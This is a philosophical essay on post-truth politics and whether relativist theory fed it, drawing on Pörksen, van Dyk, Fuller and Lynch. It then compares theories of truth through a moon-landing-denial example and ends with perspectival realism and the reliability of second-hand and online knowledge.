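The media scholar Bernhard Pörksen (2018), in *Die neuen Wahrheitskriege*, attacks the idea that politicians learned from theorists. He has a stake in this, because his first book was a set of conversations with the constructivist Heinz von Foerster. Wingert quotes its title, "Truth Is the Invention of a Liar", as a relativist slogan. Still, Pörksen's objection is good. He finds the evidence extremely weak, with critics repeating the same five quotations, and remarks that nobody has ever caught Trump reading the philosopher Richard Rorty. Above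 all, Trump and Vladimir Putin doubt only what their opponents say. They are realists about their own claims, whereas a consistent relativist would have to treat those claims as no truer than anyone else's.

Pörksen thinks they follow the script of the American tobacco industry, which is to attack the experts and their institutions, then build up pseudo-experts who turn findings into mere opinions, and finally celebrate the resulting doubt while pushing one's own dogma. This is close to Kumkar's account of alternative facts as a way of avoiding action. But this script works only if an audience is willing to treat findings as opinions, and Pörksen needs to explain where this willingness comes from.

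Pörksen's explanation is mainly about the media. A social media feed shows a researched article and a complete invention side by side in the same format, as if they were of equal value. He applies Boghossian's term for a philosophical doctrine to page design. If he is right, people can come to behave like relativists without having read any relativist philosophy, and Duben's comparison with an escaped virus is unnecessary.

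Pörksen concedes that postmodern thinking has become too powerful in humanities seminars, where introductory books teach that nearly everything is a construction and students repeat "there is no truth" like a creed. But he regards these seminars as politically powerless. Fuller disagrees, which makes him an unexpected ally of Zoglauer on this question. He holds that academics shape the next generation by teaching it, and that social media now let everyone practise postmodernism in daily life. Public Seminar's *The Political and Intellectual Entanglements of Post-Truth*, a review of Fuller, likewise describes the idea that truth depends on discourse as having moved from universities into public debate.

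Neither account traces how the idea spread, and the voting figures do not suggest a direct influence. In 2016 Trump did best among white voters without a college degree, who were the least likely to have attended such a seminar. The idea may have influenced them indirectly through teachers and journalists, but establishing this would require a study of what those teachers and journalists passed on.

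In *Krise der Faktizität?*, the sociologist Silke van Dyk (2017) asks whether critical scholarship prepared the ground for Trump, and answers both no and yes. She says no serious postmodern theorist ever claimed that we cannot count the people at two events and compare the numbers. She adds that critics who call Trump a postmodernist lump together very different schools of thought. But she faults many critical scholars for showing only that an institution or belief has a history and could be different, without arguing that it *ought* to be. Anyone can use such criticism, including people who deny evolution or climate change. She cites Latour's alarm at discovering the wrong sort of allies, and notes that some climate change deniers appeal to social constructivism.

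Fuller is the clearest case of a theory about science supplying arguments for a political campaign. As Lynch recounts, he used the symmetry principle to argue that intelligent design, the view that living things show the work of a designer, was a serious scientific contender. In 2005 he testified for a school board in Dover, Pennsylvania, that wanted pupils to hear about intelligent design in biology lessons. The judge ruled against the board. The campaign had its own religious motives, however, and would have existed without Fuller.

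Van Dyk also identifies causes that have nothing to do with relativism. She cites a study of four leading American newspapers by Maxwell and Jules Boykoff, who found that between 1988 and 2002 the papers gave nearly equal space to both sides on whether humans cause climate change. By following a norm of balance, the journalists presented a finding as one opinion among others. Politicians, meanwhile, defended market reforms as facts to which there was no alternative. Van Dyk borrows the phrase "factual post-politics" for this period from the political theorist Frieder Vogelmann, who later, in *The Problem of Post-Truth* (2018), rejected "post-truth" as a failed concept. If a government uses "the facts" to end arguments about policy, voters who hate the policy may turn against the facts too. Zoglauer's warning about relativism needs this addition, because exaggerated appeals to facts can also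 damage democratic debate.

Lynch gives the best support for this warning. He doubts that the public benefits when experts lose their standing. He thinks that experts do not run the country, and that powerful people use them when it suits them and can use doubt about them just as well. Even the Reformation had a new elite in Luther and Calvin. Lynch is particularly critical of Fuller's remark, made after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, that "American democracy is very healthy". Fuller's reason was that elections had reversed the country's direction in 2016 and 2020. Lynch replies that Fuller treats a coup attempt as a disagreement about how to read the Constitution.

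Fuller can praise these reversals only if there is a truth about how people voted that power does not settle. If those who control the rules could also settle how people voted, no election could remove them. The people who stormed the Capitol believed, or said they believed, that Trump had really won, and Lynch notes that they refused any evidence to the contrary. They were therefore not relativists about the vote. Relativism would instead have done damage among the election officials and judges who rejected the claim, by leading them to see their count as only one more perspective.

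## Theories of truth, perspectival realism and second-hand knowledge

A theory of truth is about what makes a claim true, which people easily confuse with how to find out whether it is true. A parent may use a thermometer to find out that a child has a fever, but the fever is a state of the child's body and would be there without the thermometer. Similarly, philosophers who disagree about what truth is may use the same tests for it.

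The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* (2006) presents the correspondence, coherence and pragmatist theories as the classic accounts of truth. German debates usually add the consensus theory, which the philosopher Jürgen Habermas developed in the early 1970s. To compare the four, suppose the members of a closed group believe that NASA staged the moon landings. Their beliefs are consistent and they all agree. The belief is also useful to them, because it gives them friends and the pleasure of having seen through a fraud. In fact, twelve astronauts walked on the moon between 1969 and 1972.

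### Correspondence and the problem of checking

According to the correspondence theory, a belief is true if and only if it corresponds to a fact. In the modern version, facts are entities made up of objects and their properties or relations. The proposition that Neil Armstrong walked on the moon consists of Armstrong, the moon and the relation of walking on, and it is true because the world contains a fact with the same parts in the same arrangement. No fact matches the group's proposition that NASA staged the landings, so that proposition is false, however consistent, popular or useful it may be.

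The standard difficulty is explaining what correspondence is in harder cases. "Nobody walked on the moon before 1969" is true, but it is hard to identify what in the world it corresponds to. A defender of the correspondence theory can accept negative facts, such as an absence of walkers, or look for a more complicated relation between such propositions and ordinary facts.

Another complaint is that nobody can compare a belief directly with the world, because every check only produces another belief. In *Der erkenntnistheoretische Realismus*, the philosopher Franz von Kutschera traces this worry to the ancient Greek thinker Xenophanes, who wrote that even someone who happened to say the truth would not know it. Von Kutschera thinks epistemology has faced a dilemma ever since, in which realism seems to lead to scepticism and anti-realism to relativism. But the complaint is about finding out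 what is true. Astronauts would still have walked on the moon even if neither the group nor its critics could settle the matter.

In *Fake News im Zeitalter der Social Media*, the information scientists Zimmer, Scheibe and colleagues confuse whether a statement is true with whether a person can check it. They reject the correspondence theory for news because they think a person would have to perceive the event directly, which news readers cannot do. By this reasoning, "Armstrong is walking on the moon" could correspond to the facts for Armstrong but not for someone watching television at home. The theory requires only that Armstrong was walking on the moon, not that the person judging the statement perceived it directly.

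### Coherence, consensus and usefulness

According to the coherence theory, a belief is true if and only if it belongs to a coherent system of beliefs. The group's belief meets this condition, so it counts as true. But its opposite also counts as true, because the beliefs of NASA's engineers fit together too. A coherence theorist must then either accept a contradiction about 1969 or make truth relative to a system.

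Zimmer and colleagues illustrate the coherence theory with a case from Berlin. In 2016 a volunteer helper claimed that a 24-year-old refugee had died of a fever after queueing for days in the snow outside a government office. The claim appeared on Facebook, and the German press agency dpa and Spiegel Online reported the death. The magazine Focus quoted a friend of the volunteer, who said that the man had practically died in the volunteer's arms. The reports fitted together, but the volunteer had invented the story. Zimmer and colleagues conclude that there is no satisfactory answer to what counts as truth, because each theory can contradict the others. Yet they can call the Berlin story fake news only because nobody died, which is a correspondence theorist's reason. Coherence was also a poor *test* of truth here, because the reports all went back to one person, and agreement between reports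 is good evidence only if they have independent origins.

A coherence theorist can require a system of beliefs to account for all the available evidence as well as be consistent. The group then has to explain the moon rocks, which geologists in many countries have examined. It can do so by claiming that the geologists are part of the conspiracy, so the stricter standard makes the group's belief more complicated but doesn't make it false. In 1906, the British idealist Harold Joachim took the more radical view that only the "whole complete truth" is true without qualification and that any single judgement is true only to a degree. Neither the group nor an astronaut can claim to possess that whole, so by his account even "Armstrong walked on the moon" is only partly true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the coherence theory is hard to hold without some form of idealism, because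 people's beliefs would have to constitute the world they are about. In the case of the moon landings, such idealism comes close to ontological relativism.

In its crude form, the consensus theory makes a claim true if everyone in a group agrees on it. By this standard the group's belief is true, but it would stop being true as soon as one member began to doubt it. Habermas's version is more demanding. It makes a claim true if everyone would agree to it in a discussion that is open to all, in which all have equal influence and only the better argument counts. A closed group fails this condition because it would have to let in astronomers and retired engineers and answer their objections. Zimmer and colleagues think that discussions of Habermas's kind take place on Facebook and Twitter. This overstates how well those platforms meet his conditions, since users can block their critics and an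 algorithm determines whose posts get attention.

Open discussion is an excellent test of truth. The historian of science Cornelius Borck argues in *Wahrheit, Wirklichkeit und die Medien der Aufklärung* that science can reach reliable knowledge only because it may question everything. But a definition of truth as ideal agreement has trouble with facts that left no trace. Ramses II either sneezed on his tenth birthday or did not, but even the fairest discussion could not lead people to agree on which. Ideal participants would agree about the moon landing because the evidence persuaded them, and that evidence exists because astronauts went there. Their agreement therefore does not make the landing real. Habermas himself gave up the consensus definition in the 1990s.

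The pragmatic theory goes back to the American philosophers Charles Sanders Peirce and William James. One of its slogans is that truth is what is satisfactory to believe. Taken crudely, the slogan makes the group's belief true while the members enjoy it, and false for a member whose marriage it ruins. The standard objection is that falsehoods can be useful and truths can be useless or painful.

James held that a true belief will never conflict with later experience, so comfort alone does not make a belief true. The group's belief has faced such a conflict since 2009, when a NASA spacecraft orbiting the moon began to photograph the equipment at the landing sites. Members can still dismiss the pictures as more forgeries and stay satisfied all their lives. On Peirce's version, this would not save their belief, because he identified truth with what would remain settled at the end of prolonged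 inquiry, and inquirers could one day visit the sites. But his version shares the problem of the pharaoh's sneeze, since some questions would stay open no matter how long anyone inquired.

Peirce did not reject the correspondence theory outright, but he complained that it gives only a "nominal" definition of truth, cut off from experience, belief and doubt. The philosopher Susan Haack reads the pragmatists as leaving room for a kind of correspondence, because scientific inquiry is constrained by an independent world. On this reading, Peirce's main contribution is an account of how inquirers approach the truth, which a correspondence theorist can accept.

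### Which theories Zoglauer can accept

In the English edition of *Konstruierte Wahrheiten*, Zoglauer warns relativists and social constructivists that their own position gives them no grounds to object when Trump and other post-factualists understand truth differently. This warning counts against the crude coherence and consensus theories, which would make it true for the group that the landing was staged.

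In *Halbwahrheiten*, Gess writes that a claim succeeds in the post-factual world through its narrative coherence or its ability to win agreement, whether or not it is true. The two crude theories define truth by these same properties. Anyone who held one of them would have to call the successful claims true, and so could not criticise post-factual debate for its indifference to truth.

Zoglauer discusses agreement in a section of the companion chapter called "Wahrheit durch Konsens?" ("Truth through Consensus?"). The question mark suggests that his answer is no. The section comes directly before the one on truth relativism, so he probably thinks that basing truth on agreement leads to relativism. It is less clear whether he has the same objection to Habermas's ideal version, but a realist has good reason to reject ideal consensus as a definition of truth and keep it as a test. The correspondence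 theory fits most easily with Zoglauer's belief in one reality independent of us. However, Wolf reports only that Zoglauer asks in the book whether people can call something true when it corresponds to reality, which is not an endorsement.

In his chapter of the collection he edited with Zoglauer, Klimczak instead treats the real world as a set of sufficiently proven "represented worlds", which are roughly accounts that have stood up to testing. The moon landing would then count as real because the accounts of it have stood up. Klimczak adds that his model remains productive even if one assumes subjective or "alternative" realities, which Zoglauer's realism rules out.

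### Perspectival realism

The correspondence theory does not explain how people with limited senses and inherited concepts could know the facts. Perspectival realism, with which Zoglauer ends the companion chapter, offers an explanation. As a view about science, it is a twenty-first-century topic, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perspectivism in Science*, and has no agreed definition. Its defenders share a visual metaphor and typically make a claim about knowledge rather than about what exists.

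Michela Massimi, a philosopher of science at the University of Edinburgh, is the best-known current defender of perspectival realism. Massimi (2020) uses electrons to separate what the world fixes from what depends on a perspective. Electrons exist in nature whatever anyone's perspective, but what people can claim to know about them depends on one. Physicists now say that electrons have half-integral spin (spin is a kind of built-in rotation that comes only in fixed amounts). They need quantum mechanics to say this, so a physicist in 1900 could not have known it or even stated it, although the electrons in her laboratory behaved as they do today.

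Two perspectives can differ without contradicting each other if each leaves something unsaid. Someone standing north of a launch tower sees the rocket to the left of it, and someone standing south sees it to the right. Their statements seem to conflict until they say where they are standing. "Left as seen from the north" and "right as seen from the south" are both true for everybody, and each observer can work out what the other sees. An engineer and a historian also give different accounts of Apollo 11, one about fuel and navigation, the other about the Cold War, and a longer account could contain both. The claim that the landing was staged is incompatible with these accounts even if "as seen by the group" is added, because the group denies that the flight the engineer describes ever reached the moon.

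According to Wolf, Zoglauer asks whether activists from opposing camps can understand the same points for debate, or whether they experience parallel realities. A perspectival realist can reply that the activists live in one reality but notice different parts of it. One may be right about miners' jobs and the other about floods, but if they disagree about whether the sea level has risen, one of them is wrong.

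Inconsistent scientific models are a harder case. Physicists model the atomic nucleus both as a drop of liquid, in which each particle interacts strongly with its neighbours, and as a system of shells, in which the particles move almost independently. The drop model helps to explain how nuclei split, and the shell model explains why certain numbers of particles make a nucleus especially stable. Taken literally, the models contradict each other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists inconsistent models among the main grounds for criticism, because a perspectivist who stops taking them literally seems to reduce them to tools for prediction. Massimi (2022), in *Perspectival realism*, treats models as something like blueprints, from which several communities of scientists draw conclusions and then correct one another. This explains how inconsistent models can help people learn about a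 real nucleus, but not what the nucleus is like where the models conflict.

Critics of perspectival realism suspect that it leads back to relativism. Natalie Alana Ashton (2020), in *Scientific Perspectives, Feminist Standpoints, and Non-Silly Relativism*, describes it as an attempt to accept that knowledge depends on history and culture while avoiding relativism about knowledge. A claim that Massimi attributes to the relativist shows the danger: the half-integral spin of electrons depends on our accepted scientific perspective. A realist can agree if this means that our grounds for the claim depend on a perspective, but if it means that the spin itself does, the result is ontological relativism.

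Even the harmless reading may lead back to relativism through the standards of evidence. The moon-landing group also has a perspective, and one of its standards is never to trust an official source. If every perspective has its own standards, it is unclear why the group's perspective is worse than NASA's.

The best reply is that perspectives overlap. People who deny the moon landings point out that no stars appear in the astronauts' photographs. This argument depends on how cameras work, which anyone can test by photographing a brightly lit street at night with a short exposure. The stars will be missing from that photograph too. The test requires only a question that both sides can investigate, not a view from nowhere. The deniers could still refuse to trust any test with a camera, but they would then lose their own argument about the stars.

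This reply leads to the opposite complaint, that perspectival realism adds nothing to ordinary realism. Few realists have ever thought that scientists see the world from no point of view. In *Putting Realism in Perspectivism*, Ioannis Votsis mentions the philosopher John Dupré, a realist who denies that nature can be "cut at the joints", or sorted into kinds along natural boundaries. Massimi herself raises the challenge in *Perspectivism*, asking what middle ground is left that other moderate forms of realism have not already explored. One such form is structural realism, which holds that science is right about the structure of the world, if not about everything in it.

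Perspectival realism probably adds nothing as a view about what exists, but it is more useful against von Kutschera's dilemma. Realism leads to scepticism if knowing a fact means stepping outside every perspective to compare belief and world. A perspectival realist holds that we can know a fact from within a perspective, much as we can see a house without seeing all its sides at once. That may be enough for Zoglauer, who needs a way out of relativism and not a new metaphysics, though it means that his position depends mostly on the realism.

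### Information and second-hand knowledge

Nearly everyone's perspective on the moon landings consists of what other people said, wrote or filmed. The book's last chapter is about whether this can amount to knowledge.

Information in the everyday sense can be stored in a database that nobody reads, and some of it is false, although some philosophers reserve the word for true content. Knowledge requires a person who knows. On the traditional analysis, that person must believe the claim and have good grounds for it, and the claim must be true. The textbook *Inferring and Explaining* illustrates the need for truth with a district attorney who has physical evidence, a motive and witnesses against a man who did not commit the crime. The attorney sincerely believes that the man is guilty and has a strong case, but he doesn't know it, because it is false. A juror who believes that the man is innocent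 because she likes his face is right, but she doesn't know that he is innocent, because she lacks good grounds.

A pupil who reads in an encyclopedia that Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969 has a true belief and, it seems, good grounds for it. If this is not knowledge, hardly anyone knows that people have been to the moon, or even their own date of birth. Philosophers disagree about what makes such trust reasonable. Followers of David Hume want the reader to have evidence that the source is reliable, while followers of Thomas Reid allow her to trust it until she has a reason for doubt. If she knows that the encyclopedia has a good record, she satisfies both. Members of the moon-landing group cannot reproach her for relying on others, because they do so too. None of them has seen the studio where they believe NASA filmed the landing.

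Jonathan Rauch (2021), in *The Constitution of Knowledge*, calls outsourcing reality to a social network "humankind's greatest innovation". He means a network of people, such as researchers and journalists, who check one another's claims. A search engine gives access to their results but also to everything they would have rejected, so the user still has to tell the two apart. *Die Google-Gesellschaft* quotes the journalist Mathias Bröckers, who wrote an online diary about conspiracy theories on the attacks of 11 September 2001 and said that it would have been unthinkable without Google. He noted that two or three search terms lead within seconds to both enlighteners and cranks.

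In Wolf's example of the layperson with the medical databases, a diagnosis requires applying general information to a particular person, which takes more than looking up a fact. Suppose a database correctly states that a rare disease causes a certain rash in nine out of ten patients, and a man with the rash concludes that he very probably has the disease. Suppose also that one person in 10,000 has the disease, and that one in twenty people without it has the same rash for a different reason. In a population of a million, 100 people have the disease and 90 of them have the rash, but so do about 50,000 people without the disease. Based on the rash alone, the man's chance of having the disease is below 0.2 per cent.

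Everything he read was true, and he read it honestly and carefully. He may well *know* that the disease causes the rash in nine out of ten patients, but he isn't justified in concluding from this that he has the disease. If he does turn out to have it, his belief was true only by luck and so was not knowledge.

His lack of understanding cannot be the whole explanation. A woman whose doctor tells her that she has pneumonia may understand as little about lungs as he does about rashes, yet she knows what is wrong with her. Her doctor listened to her chest and looked at an X-ray, so she is relying on a judgement about her own case, whereas the man has only statements about patients in general. Understanding matters for making the diagnosis. Without it, he cannot tell which other illnesses to rule out, or whether a treatment that suits most patients would harm him.

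He also has to judge the source without being able to check the medical claims himself. The philosopher Alvin Goldman pointed out in 2001 that laypeople can use indirect evidence, such as an expert's track record, possible conflicts of interest and the agreement of other experts. The man can find out whether the owner of the database sells the cure it recommends. He should give less weight to the agreement of other websites if they copied the same text, as with the Berlin newspapers, whose reports all came from the same volunteer. Indirect evidence also strongly supports the moon landings. The Soviet Union had its own space experts and a strong interest in exposing an American fraud, but it never disputed that the astronauts had landed. Someone who knows this has good grounds for believing in the landings without knowing anything about rockets.
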